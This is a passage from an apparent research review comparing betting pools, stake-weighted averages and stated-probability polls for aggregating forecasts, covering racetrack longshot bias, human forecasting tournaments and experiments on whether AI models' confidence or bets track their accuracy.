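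Brown and Lin (2003), in *Racetrack Betting and Consensus of Subjective Probabilities*, relaxed the assumption that bettors know the final odds. In their model, bettors arrive one at a time, and each bets the same sum on whichever horse has the best expected payout at the current odds. The shares of money still converge to the Eisenberg–Gale prices. Brown and Lin computed those prices for several races, using a standard family of distributions for the bettors' beliefs. In one four-horse race, the average beliefs were 0.12, 0.12, 0.38 and 0.38, and the prices were 0.15, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, so the longshots were overpriced and the favourites underpriced. With other distributions, this bias sometimes reversed. In one such two-horse race, the average belief for the favourite was 0.52 and its price was 0.53.

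Disagreement is probably not the whole explanation at racetracks. Snowberg and Wolfers group Ali's and Manski's models with the risk theory their test rejected, because they all make the same predictions about exactas if bettors judge an exacta as a single gamble. But the argument about pools of AI forecasters assumes only that the forecasters disagree and bet to maximise expected winnings, so it doesn't depend on the racetrack evidence.

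The price depends on the bettors' attitude to risk. With the same beliefs and stakes, a market of Kelly bettors gives the weighted average of 0.775 instead of 0.70. Wolfers and Zitzewitz conclude that prices are usually close to the average belief in a broad class of models. Gjerstad (2005), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, found that the price depends heavily on how much bettors dislike risk. The operator of a pool of AI systems may be able to dictate how they bet, which a racetrack can't do. If the systems belong to different companies, the operator has to guess how they bet.

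The payout rule also matters, because the operator of a weighted-score mechanism has every forecaster's probability and can calculate 0.775 directly. Manski's result is therefore an argument against inferring a probability from the odds, but not against using stakes to weight an average of stated probabilities. The accuracy of that average still depends on how informative the stakes are.

### Strategic reports to an average

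Collecting stated probabilities doesn't solve the problem if forecasters care about the combined result. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, studied a group that averages its members' reported probabilities with equal weights, then divides its shared wealth between outcomes in proportion to the average. All members benefit equally from the group's wealth and have the same logarithmic utility. Nobody places an individual bet, so this is a linear pool with no stakes.

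Each member wants the group's probability to equal its own belief, so it exaggerates to offset the others. Suppose two members believe 0.90 and 0.60. The first reports 1 to pull the average up toward 0.90. The second then reports 0.20, which brings the average to exactly 0.60. Neither can do better by changing its report. Honest reports would have averaged 0.75. With two members, the result is always the median of 0.5 and their two beliefs.

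A risk-neutral betting pool would also settle at 0.60 if the two members had equal money. Chambers and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of people and outcomes. When all members report strategically in this way, their average report equals the parimutuel price with equal wealth, and each member's report matches how it would have split its money between the outcomes. In the five-forecaster example, the forecasters at 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65 would report 1 and the other two would report 0, so the equally weighted average would be 0.60, the same as the pool price.

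Equal weighting therefore avoids the distortions of a betting pool only if forecasters report honestly. The result assumes that members know one another's beliefs, keep their own opinions after hearing the others', and have an interest in the group's decision. An AI forecaster rewarded only by a proper score for its own forecast has no such interest, so the result wouldn't apply to it. It could apply to a company whose model helps set a probability that the company wants to be high.

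### What pool odds still get right

Defenders of betting pools reply that the bias is small compared with what the odds get right. Griffith thought it remarkable how closely the odds matched the results, and Whelan describes the two as highly correlated. The bias also doesn't change the ranking in the American data, where horses with more money on them win more often. A horse with 0.8% of the money wins about 0.4% of its races, and a favourite with 40% wins about 46%.

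Freeman and Pennock make a broader case for pools. They cite several studies in which parimutuel odds gave accurate and well-calibrated forecasts, and a laboratory experiment by Plott, Wit and Yang in which the pools combined information successfully. They also tested whether forecasters have reason to lie. In their version of the pool, each forecaster gives a probability and a budget to a program, which moves the forecaster's money to the better side as the odds change. They ran this on 1,643 sets of forecasts from the online contest ProbabilitySports, with between 64 and 1,574 forecasters in each, and assigned the budgets at random.

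| Budgets | Forecasters who could profit by misreporting |
|---|---|
| Very unequal (20% of forecasters have 80% of the money) | 0.07% |
| Moderately unequal | less than 0.01% |
| Equal | none |

Forecasters almost never gained by lying, even though the pool, unlike the weighted-score mechanism, doesn't guarantee honest reports. Freeman and Pennock also prove that the incentive to lie disappears as the number of forecasters grows, and that nobody gains by splitting a budget between several accounts.

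These results address the worry about dishonesty but not the one about averaging. Even if all five forecasters in the example are honest, the pool settles at 0.60, five points below their average. A gambler choosing between horses needs only a correct ranking, but a person deciding whether to insure against an event needs the probability itself. An operator can measure a stable error and correct for it, and the American bias hardly changed in 50 years. But the correction works only where the bias stays the same, and one learned from American races would have made Hong Kong's odds worse.

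## Trials that compared betting with averaging among people

In the five-forecaster example, a betting pool settles at 0.60, while the average of the stated probabilities is 0.65. Racetrack data can't show which method is more accurate, because nobody asks racegoers for their probabilities. Experimenters can collect both bets and stated probabilities from the same people. Those who think betting brings out what people know expect the odds to be more accurate than the average, while those who think the payout rule distorts that knowledge expect the average to be more accurate.

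### Betting pools in the laboratory

Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *Information Aggregation and Beliefs in Experimental Parimutuel Betting Markets*, ran betting pools with 128 people in Strasbourg. In each round a computer randomly picked one of two colours as the winning colour. Eight bettors each privately drew a ball from an urn in which three of the four balls were that colour. They then took turns betting one unit on a colour, after seeing the earlier bets and current odds, and the winners shared the pool.

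Because the experimenters knew every draw, they could calculate the probability justified by all eight balls. Suppose six balls point to red and two to blue. The odds for red are then 3⁴ = 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. If everybody bets on the colour of their own ball, only 75% of the money is on red. Averaging the private probabilities gives even less, 62.5%, because six people forecast 75% and two forecast 25%. To get closer to 98.8%, people have to learn from each other's bets.

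The researchers ran three versions, each with four groups of bettors playing 20 rounds. In the first, people only bet. In the second, eight observers watched each group and stated probabilities. In the third, all eight bettors also stated probabilities before each bet. The researchers used a proper scoring rule to pay people for accurate probabilities. Every group got the same balls, so luck in the draws can't explain the differences.

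| Who stated probabilities | Information captured by the odds | Average error of the final odds | Pools with a longshot bias | Average error of the stated probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 30 points | 87.5% | – |
| Eight observers | 53% | 28 points | 69% | 30 points |
| The bettors | 68% | 21 points | 44% | 9 points |

The information measure is 0% when the odds match the average odds from random betting, and 100% when they match the odds that would result if every bettor could see all the earlier balls. By the end of each round, one colour had at least a 90% chance, given the evidence, so the researchers counted a pool as biased if 75% or less of the money was on that colour.

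Asking bettors for their probabilities halved the share of biased pools. Each of the four groups that both bet and stated probabilities captured more information than any of the other eight groups. If asking made no difference, four groups would all do better than four others, or all do worse, only about 3% of the time. According to the 2007 paper, the bias vanished in these groups, but 44% of their pools were still biased. In the published version, Koessler, Noussair and Ziegelmeyer (2012) say only that stating beliefs reduces the bias.

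The last row of the table compares betting and asking in the same crowd. On average, the final odds were 21 points away from the probability justified by all eight balls. Just before the last bet, the average of people's stated probabilities was 9 points away from the probability justified by the information available then. Odds from eight equal bets can only move in steps of one eighth, but that explains an error of about six points at most.

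The same column contains evidence for stakes. People who bet stated much better probabilities than observers, who missed by 30 points. Part of this gap arose because the observers watched less informative betting. When Koessler and colleagues compared only cases with identical earlier bets and balls, the bettors still earned about 10% more from their stated probabilities.

Many of the mistakes were bets on the longshot by people whose own ball pointed to the favourite. Stating a probability almost eliminated these bets, perhaps because it drew attention to the chance of winning instead of the size of the payout, or just because it made people more careful. Koessler and colleagues note that random betting would produce a longshot bias by itself, since it pushes the odds towards one half.

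### Markets against polls

The largest trials come from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast political and economic events. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) covers two seasons, 261 events and more than 2,400 people. The project randomly assigned these people to a market or a poll. Those in the market traded contracts with each other and competed on earnings, while those in the polls stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on Brier scores. The comparison left out the superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

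In both seasons the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then recalibrated the result. Their lead was largest early in long-running questions. Besides these statistical adjustments, the team polls also differed from the market because team members could discuss the questions.

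A later trial found a smaller gap between betting and averaging. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared team polls with a market on 136 questions from the tournament's fourth season. Each system had about 400 ordinary forecasters and between 120 and 140 elite ones, who had finished in the top 2% in an earlier season. The tournament's Brier scores add the squared errors on both outcomes, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

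| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Elite forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of poll forecasts | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Market price | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Poll forecasts with recency, weights and extremizing | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Among ordinary forecasters, the market again scored between the simple mean and the fully treated polls. Among elite forecasters, even the simple mean scored slightly better than the market. The overall difference between markets and fully treated polls was 0.015, which could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The difference between elite and ordinary crowds was 0.045 and clearly significant. However, many elite forecasters chose which system they used, so the elite column is not a randomised comparison.

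Much of the change from the earlier result is due to the design of the market. The 2017 comparison used an ordinary market, where each trade needs a willing buyer and a willing seller. The fourth season used an automated market, where a program was always ready to trade at a price that moved with each purchase. The project had compared the two designs in the third season, with about 750 people assigned at random to each. Over 147 questions, the automated market scored 0.211 and the ordinary market 0.245. The ordinary market did worst on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened, when a person with information may find nobody to trade with.

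The elite market's prices were also too close to 50%. Its calibration error was 0.021, against 0.009 for the elite polls. Atanasov and colleagues extremized the prices using the setting that had worked best in the previous season, which moves a price of 80% to about 86%. This improved the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161 and removed most of its gap to the polls. The prices reflected the traders' information but understated the likelier outcome's chances, as racetrack odds do for favourites.

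Earnings were a noisier sign of skill than Brier scores. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between ranks in consecutive seasons was 0.20 in the markets and 0.38 in the polls, probably because one large bet can largely determine a trader's earnings for the season. This is a problem for markets that weight traders by past winnings. But the markets were as good as the polls for identifying the best forecasters. When the top traders moved to an elite poll, they scored about the same as newcomers who had qualified through polls.

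### Traders who also stated their beliefs

Comparing a market with a poll means comparing different people. In its third season, the Good Judgment Project removed this difference by requiring 535 traders to state the probability they believed each time they placed an order. They placed about 46,000 orders on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test another nuclear weapon before March 2014. The traders earned nothing for stating accurate probabilities, and the project combined these probabilities using settings it had chosen from other people's forecasts in an earlier season.

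| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 |
| Also extremized | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the fully treated beliefs | 0.210 |

Betting did much better than the simple mean of people's stated beliefs. Dropping old beliefs closed more than half the gap, and weighting by past accuracy put the beliefs ahead. The project gave the worst forecaster a weight of 0.1 and the best a weight of 1, then raised both to the fourth power, so the best counted 10,000 times as much as the worst.

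The beliefs' final lead over the price is small, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%, and could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Averaging the price with the beliefs improved significantly on the price alone (p = 0.004) and gave a better score on 85% of the questions. The combination and the beliefs both scored 0.210, but the combination's advantage over the price was more consistent across questions.

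Neither method was consistently better calibrated. In the first half of a question's life, the beliefs had a calibration error of 0.014 and the price 0.021. In the second half, the beliefs had become overconfident, and their error was 0.031 while the price's was 0.019. The average of the two had the smallest error in both halves, 0.008 and 0.014. So when people state probabilities as well as trade, an operator can combine the two to reduce calibration error.

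The traders could see the market price when they stated their beliefs, so those beliefs reflected some of what other traders knew. The trial therefore doesn't show that asking people for their beliefs would work as well without a market. It does show that the price left out some of what the traders knew. The correlation between people's order prices and their stated beliefs was only 0.66, and in 16% of orders a trader accepted a price that, by their own stated belief, would lose money. Some of these people were cashing in a bet that had gone well.

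### Bias, information and noise

These trials rank the methods but don't explain the ranking. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, uses four years of tournament data to split forecast accuracy into bias, information and noise. Bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is how much of what determines the event the forecaster has picked up. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the event.

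Their model treats an event as the result of many signals with a total Z*, which follows a normal distribution with variance 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. Forecaster k sees only some of the signals, along with irrelevant ones, and adds them up to Zₖ. The three parts are then

bias = mean of Zₖ − mean of Z*

information γ = covariance of Zₖ and Z*

noise = variance of Zₖ − γ

The forecaster believes that it has no bias or noise, and therefore states the probability

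pₖ = Φ(Zₖ/√(1 − γ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The more information a forecaster has, the smaller the denominator and the bolder the forecast. With γ = 0.5 and Zₖ = 0.5, the probability is 76%. A bias of 0.3 raises Zₖ to 0.8 and the probability to 87%, although the forecaster knows nothing more.

A simple average mainly reduces noise. For untrained individuals 30 days before the outcome, noise reduction improved the Brier score by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. But averaging also increased bias and lost information, which together worsened the score by about 0.02. Averaging adds bias because probabilities can't go beyond 0 or 1, so errors in forecasts near either end mostly push them towards the middle. Averaging on a stretched scale similar to log-odds removed nearly all of this added bias. The lost information is harder to recover, because an average treats all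 disagreement as noise. In the Strasbourg example, six people had seen one colour and two the other, and their disagreement was evidence that should have been added up.

Prediction markets extracted more of the crowd's scattered information than any other method. They also reduced bias and noise, though statistical methods trained on past results did so slightly better. Recalibration was the most useful part of those statistical methods. Recalibrating an average, with no other adjustment, did about as well as combinations that also used recency and track records. The market results come from only one season, so they are less certain than the others.

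A plain average of superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as any other method. Satopää and colleagues suggest that people who have already shared information in a team disagree mostly because of noise, which averaging is good at removing. Markets are therefore most useful when people know different things and have no other way to share them.

### How much money adds

Markets forecast better than surveys only when the researchers did little to process the survey answers. In the study of traders, processing the stated beliefs improved their score by 0.073, from 0.283 to 0.210, while the market price differed from the best version by 0.017. Trials that compare a market with an unweighted survey mean are therefore likely to favour the market. In four projects that forecast whether 103 published findings would replicate, market prices were on the right side of 50% for 73% of the findings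 and average survey beliefs for 66%, according to *Predicting replicability* (2021). Extremizing the survey averages could not have closed that gap, because it never moves a forecast across 50%, but weighting people by skill might have.

The trials provide less evidence about the effect of using real money. The tournament's traders each started with 10,000 units of play money and competed for rank. They received a gift card for taking part, regardless of how well they did. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) describes the evidence on real money as mixed. Play-money markets forecast sports about as well as real-money markets, but real money improved accuracy on other events.

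Studies of real-money markets outside the laboratory also can't show whether betting or averaging is more accurate, because bettors and poll respondents are different people. *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) found that the Las Vegas betting market on American football was only 1% more accurate than a poll of enthusiasts. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* reported that superforecasters predicted central-bank decisions more accurately than Polymarket, a real-money market, with an average Brier score of 0.135 against Polymarket's 0.159. But this compared a selected group with an open market, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result.

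None of these trials tested pure stake weighting, which averages people's stated probabilities, weighting each by the size of that person's bet. Everyone in the Strasbourg trial bet the same amount. The tournament's traders gave both a probability and a bet, but the project weighted their probabilities by recency and accuracy.

### Differences between people and AI forecasters

Some of the market's advantage over a simple average arose because people state a belief and don't revisit it for weeks, whereas the market price moves when some traders react to news. In the study of traders, dropping old beliefs from the simple average closed about 60% of its gap with the market price. AI forecasters can redo every forecast daily, so an equally weighted average of their forecasts should start closer to a market's accuracy than an average of human forecasts.

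Weights that worked for people may also fail for AI systems. The tournament's algorithm gave extra weight to forecasters who updated often and spent more time on the site. These habits are signs of effort in a volunteer, but in an AI system they depend only on its settings. Volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so answering one suggested that they knew something about it, which doesn't apply to an AI system that answers every question.

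Markets among AI systems could also avoid some problems of human markets. Human traders dislike tying up funds in questions that resolve months later, and thin trading hurt the tournament's ordinary markets. AI systems could quote a price on every question from the first day. Markets might also benefit if AI systems make research easier. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) shows theoretically that once information is easy enough to acquire, a market's accuracy can jump to perfect while a poll's improves gradually. This result depends on traders drawing the right conclusions from each other's trades, which the bettors in Strasbourg did imperfectly.

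The Strasbourg gain from asking bettors for probabilities probably doesn't carry over to AI forecasters. They already produce a probability before they bet, and they have no excitement about a big payout that the question could counteract. The remaining 21-point error in the odds is more relevant to them, because part of it comes from giving every bettor one equal bet on one side.

The volunteers worked for rank, gift cards and an invitation to join the elite group, and these incentives don't carry over to language models either. A language model has no savings to protect, so calling a number a "stake" does not by itself give the model a reason to choose it carefully. The reason has to come from training on gains and losses, as in Luo and colleagues' mechanism, or from an operator who reduces the influence of a model that loses.

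## Do AI systems stake more when they are more accurate?

Stake weighting improves a pool only if the forecasters who stake the most on a question are usually the most accurate on it. Knowing which questions are hard isn't enough. If every forecaster stakes 80 units on easy questions and 10 on hard ones, the stakes predict accuracy well across questions, but the weights within each question are equal and the result is the plain average. Most tests of AI confidence compare one model's answers to different questions, so a good result on them doesn't guarantee that stake weighting will improve a pool.

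Researchers can measure a model's confidence by asking for a number, such as 73%, or by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025), for example, averages the probabilities of all the tokens (word fragments) in an answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) also asks the same question ten times and checks how much the answers vary. Stakes learned from payouts, as in Luo and colleagues' mechanism, instead depend on a model's past performance against other forecasters.

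### Stated confidence

A model's stated confidence can rank its answers in roughly the right order even when the probabilities are far too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. After the researchers removed conjectures that were badly posed or that somebody had already settled, 87 remained. The model's average probability was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Across pairs of one conjecture it settled and one it did not, the settled one had the higher probability 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Nine successes are too few for precise estimates.

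A pool also has to compare confidence between models, and models use the scale differently. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Five models had worse Brier scores than the 0.1875 that a model would get by guessing at random and always stating 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and understated its accuracy on every type of question, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 and nearly always stated either about 25% or more than 80%. Weights proportional to stated confidence would therefore give Claude too little weight, and Flash-Lite too much when it states more than 80%.

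*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 questions about real events from the prediction market Kalshi. The questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the models could not search for news.

| Model | Wrong overall | Wrong when more than 90% confident |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35.7% | 14.7% |
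| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.7% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 27.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 32.9% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.3% | 32.4% |

A calibrated model would be wrong less than 10% of the time at this level of confidence. High confidence was a useful sign of accuracy for DeepSeek and Claude, although DeepSeek made at most about 50 such forecasts. It was almost useless for Kimi and Qwen. The models' average confidence was only two to seven percentage points higher when they were right than when they were wrong, so weighting forecasts in proportion to their confidence would be almost the same as weighting them equally.

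Nel also reports large calibration errors, up to 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but these are probably inflated. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes", and GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% only once. It was probably giving its confidence in its own answer, whether yes or no. This confusion affects the error rates in the table less.

Prompts can change a model's confidence too. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that most models were overconfident, especially about events they thought likely. But two Claude Sonnet models became extremely underconfident when the prompt asked for a narrative, and events they gave a 50% chance happened about 80% of the time. If two companies use the same model with different prompts, a difference in their confidence may be weak evidence of who knows more.

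### When one copy has the relevant text

Luo and colleagues compared learned stakes with confidence weights using four small open models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 are general models, and Aloe and BioMistral had extra training on medical material. The researchers trained only the small network that sets each model's stake. They used 80% of each question set for training and held back 10% for the final test, when these networks were fixed.

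Their first experiment used yes-or-no medical questions from PubMedQA, which pairs each question with the summary of a research paper. Four copies of Aloe answered each question, and one randomly chosen copy got the summary. The researchers based confidence weights on how far each copy's output probabilities were from an even split. They also trained a central network that could see the internal states of all four copies, which an operator could not do if the copies belonged to different companies. The ECE figures are in percentage points.

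| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| One copy without the summary | 63.1% | 7.8 |
| Equal weights | 71.7% | 2.3 |
| Confidence weights | 79.2% | 2.7 |
| Learned stakes | 87.0% | 9.8 |
| Central network | 87.8% | 7.5 |
| The copy with the summary, alone | 87.6% | 7.4 |

The forecast combined using learned stakes was nearly as accurate as the informed copy's, and the operator didn't need to know which copy that was. This is strong evidence for stakes over model weighting, because the copies were identical and the researchers chose the informed one at random each time, so fixed weights could not have consistently favored it.

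The task was also easy, since a network that reads a model's internal state can readily detect whether the model has just been given a summary. A harder version used all four models, giving one the right summary and another a summary from an unrelated paper. The unrelated summary lowered the accuracy of confidence weights from 77.3% to 71.4%, below the 74.6% for equal weights. With learned stakes, accuracy fell only from 82.1% to 81.2%.

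Adding more uninformed copies weakened the result. With eight copies of Aloe, weighting by stakes still gave 87.1% accuracy, but the gap in squared error between the pool and the best copy on each question more than doubled between four copies and twelve. With the central network, the gap hardly changed. It probably grew under stake weighting because many small stakes add up. If the informed copy stakes 10 units and every other copy stakes 1, the informed copy has 77% of the weight in a pool of four and 48% in a pool of twelve.

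### When better information makes a model less certain

Confidence weights improved on equal weights in the first experiment because reading the summary usually made Aloe more certain. Luo and colleagues built another task, BayesX, in which the relevant information tends to make a model less certain. Each question asks for the probability that a cluster will become saturated. The starting probability is either 10% or 90%, and one copy of Gemma 2 is also told whether a warning signal has appeared and how reliable it is. The researchers chose signals that tend to move the correct probability towards one half.

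Suppose the starting probability is 10%, and the warning appears in 90% of cases where the event happens and 10% of cases where it does not. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a warning is

0.1 × 0.9/(0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

The informed copy should answer 0.5, while the other three answer 0.1. As in the earlier example of a forecaster who had read a report, confidence weighting gives the informed forecast no weight, so the combined probability is 0.10. Equal weights would give 0.20.

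| Forecast | Average distance from the correct probability, in points |
|---|---|
| One copy without the signal | 45.5 |
| Confidence weights | 44.0 |
| Equal weights | 33.0 |
| The copy with the signal, alone | 10.3 |
| Learned stakes | 8.7 |

On every question, confidence weighting gave the informed copy the smallest weight of the four, while learned stakes gave it the largest. The uninformed copies had lost to it in training and learned to stake little when they had no signal. In a pool of twelve copies, the error with learned stakes rose to 24.0 points, compared with 40.8 for equal weights.

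Luo and colleagues designed this task to make confidence fail, so it shows that the failure is possible and not how common it is.

### When the models differ in skill

In another experiment, all four models saw only the same question, so they differed only in what they had learned in training. The results on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, were as follows.

| Forecast | Accuracy | ECE |
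|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 76.5% | 8.1 |
| Confidence weights | 74.4% | 4.6 |
| Aloe alone (the best single model) | 79.8% | 3.2 |
| Learned stakes, linear pool | 81.2% | 7.6 |
| Learned stakes, log-odds pool | 80.3% | 2.1 |

Confidence weights did worse than equal weights because weak models can assign high confidence to wrong answers. BioMistral was right on only 47% of the questions, with a calibration error of 17 points, and Gemma 2 was right on 63%, with an error of 25 points. The stakes reflected these differences, with Aloe staking nearly four times as much as BioMistral on average.

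Confidence weights did about as well as stakes on two other question sets. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, accuracy was 86.6% with confidence and 86.8% with stakes. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it was 89.2% with confidence and 89.9% with stakes, although the networks had trained only on MMLU. On both sets, Gemma 2 alone was slightly more accurate than either linear pool.

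Luo and colleagues also measured whether the larger weights went to the more accurate models. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if models with larger weights on a question always have smaller squared errors, and about 0 if weights and errors are unrelated. On MedMCQA the average was 0.44 for confidence weights and 0.24 for stakes. But this comparison favours confidence, because when all four models choose the right answer, the most certain one automatically has the smallest squared error. Without the questions that every model answered correctly, the figures were 0.20 for confidence and 0.29 for stakes. Stakes were also slightly ahead on the other two sets, by 0.32 to 0.28 and 0.39 to 0.37. So the models did stake more when they were more accurate than the other models, but the relationship was weak.

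The experiment did not include a pool that gave each model a fixed, learned weight. Aloe deserves more weight than BioMistral on nearly any medical question, and an operator could learn this from their track records without stakes. Model weighting alone may therefore produce some or all of the gain on MedMCQA.

The models are also old and weak by the standards of late 2026, and none of the questions concerned a real future event. A lack of training data is another obstacle. The networks had roughly 146,000 of MedMCQA's 183,000 questions to learn from, whereas the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament had 297 scored questions. Someone who builds an AI forecaster on a closed model also can't read the model's internal state. Luo and colleagues suggest that such a model might instead estimate its advantage from examples in its prompt, but they did not test this.

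### Bets placed by larger models

Todasco told Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max that they had a million fictional coins and should try to end with as many as possible. They bet on whether six other models had answered each of 100 maths and logic questions correctly. Each bet could be from 1 to 100,000 coins, at even odds. The questions came in four rounds, with results after each round.

| Size of bet | Number of bets | Correct |
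|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Above 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

Part of this pattern comes from the design. A model could not bet more coins in a round than it had, so the average bet was at most about 6,700 coins in the first round and 29,000 in the last, when models had 4.3 million coins on average. Accuracy rose from 75% to 87% over the same rounds, as the bettors found out which models were weak. Large bets were therefore more common in later rounds, when bets were more accurate overall. This can't explain the accuracy of the 170 largest bets, which was much higher than the average in any round.

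Those bets may still have contained little information about particular questions. Four of the six models answered between 90% and 97% of the questions correctly, so a bettor could be right nearly every time by backing them, and could identify those models from their track records alone. Forecasts were 81.5% accurate with betting and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Since about 80% of bets won at even odds, no bettor lost coins in any round, so there was little penalty for careless stakes.

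Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) ran a harder test on real events in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four leading models searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and staked up to 100 virtual dollars at bookmakers' odds. The Brier scores in the table are the sums of the squared errors on all three outcomes.

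| Model | Average bet | Correlation of stake with confidence | Return on bets | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $84 | 0.54 | +3.7% | 0.483 |
| Grok | $61 | 0.85 | +10.3% | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.5 | $27 | 0.53 | +8.0% | 0.473 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $21 | −0.20 | −18.1% | 0.471 |

Three of the models staked more when they were more confident, but the amounts are not comparable between models. Gemini placed 48% of all the money and had the worst Brier score, while Claude placed about 8% and had one of the two best. Using these stakes as weights would have favoured the least accurate forecaster because it habitually bet close to the maximum. Dividing each model's stakes by its own average would correct for differences in typical bet size, but not for Claude's tendency to bet more when it was less confident.

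A bettor who faces market odds should stake more when its probability is further above the price, even if the probability is low. Claude's pattern followed this logic, but Claude was usually wrong about the price. It bet against the market's favourite 58% of the time and lost 24% on those bets. A flat $100 on the market's favourite in every match would have earned 10%.

Market profits are also a poor guide to accuracy. In an example from *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), an event has a 60% chance of happening and a market price of 50%. One forecaster says 45% and another says 90%. The forecaster at 45% is closer to the truth, but it bets on No and loses 20% on average, while the one at 90% bets on Yes and gains 20%. Under Luo and colleagues' payout rule, the forecaster at 90% would instead score 0.0675 worse than the other on average, so it would learn to stake nothing.

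Calculating the bets by formula doesn't solve this. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) calculated Kelly bets from AI forecasts and found they were often far too large when a model misjudged its advantage over the market price. Many models lost everything. In a pool that uses wealth as weight, a single bad bet could leave a forecaster with little or no weight, even if its other forecasts were good.

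Leading models may also agree too much for any weights to matter. In 92% of the World Cup matches, all four models rated the same result most likely. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models without search on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores within 0.009 of each other. The six models' errors on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.62.

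The case for using stakes to improve accuracy is strongest when the models in a pool see different information and have learned from thousands of resolved questions how useful that information is. In that setting, stakes raised accuracy by 15 percentage points over equal weights. If the models see the same information and differ mainly in skill, fixed model weights might do as well. The amounts a model chooses when a prompt tells it to bet are not yet reliable enough to use as weights.

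### Calibration

Learned stakes did not reliably improve calibration. Luo and colleagues found that using them in a linear pool raised expected calibration error from 2.3 to 9.8 when one copy of Aloe had the relevant text, and lowered it only from 8.1 to 7.6 on MedMCQA. On MMLU and ARC-Challenge, learned stakes lowered the error by one to two points, but confidence weights lowered it by more.

Most of the 9.8 points of calibration error came from the model itself, because the informed copy had an ECE of 7.4 on its own. The linear pool probably added the rest by pulling forecasts towards the middle. If the informed copy has 80% of the weight and gives an answer a 95% probability, and the other copies give it 50%, the combined probability is 86%. The pool picks the right answer as often as the informed copy, but gives it a lower probability.

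Another result fits this explanation. When Luo and colleagues calibrated all four models before combining them, accuracy on MedMCQA rose from 81.2% to 82.5%, but the linear pool's expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, from 7.6 to 10.6. Averaging well-calibrated forecasts that disagree tends to produce an underconfident forecast.

The pooling formula affected calibration more than the weights did. With stakes learned the same way, switching to the log-odds pool cut the ECE on MedMCQA from 7.6 to 2.1 and lowered accuracy by about one point. In the experiment with one relevant and one unrelated summary, the switch cut the ECE from 11.9 to 4.1 but lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 78.8%. An operator who uses stakes to improve accuracy therefore still needs to choose the formula carefully or recalibrate the result.

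Stakes also cannot correct an error that all the forecasters share. All four models in the World Cup study were underconfident, meaning that the results they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted. This may have been partly luck, since favourites won more often than the bookmakers' odds implied. Gemini staked the most and had the smallest calibration error on its most likely results, at 0.068, but it also had the worst Brier score. Giving it nearly half the weight might therefore have improved calibration while making the forecasts less accurate.

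## Would the longshot bias appear among AI bettors?

Racetrack bettors overrate unlikely winners, and AI systems that bet against each other might do the same. The bias should disappear among AI bettors if it comes from human taste, such as a fondness for long odds, but remain if it comes from the payout rule or from the way information is spread among the bettors.

### Love of long odds

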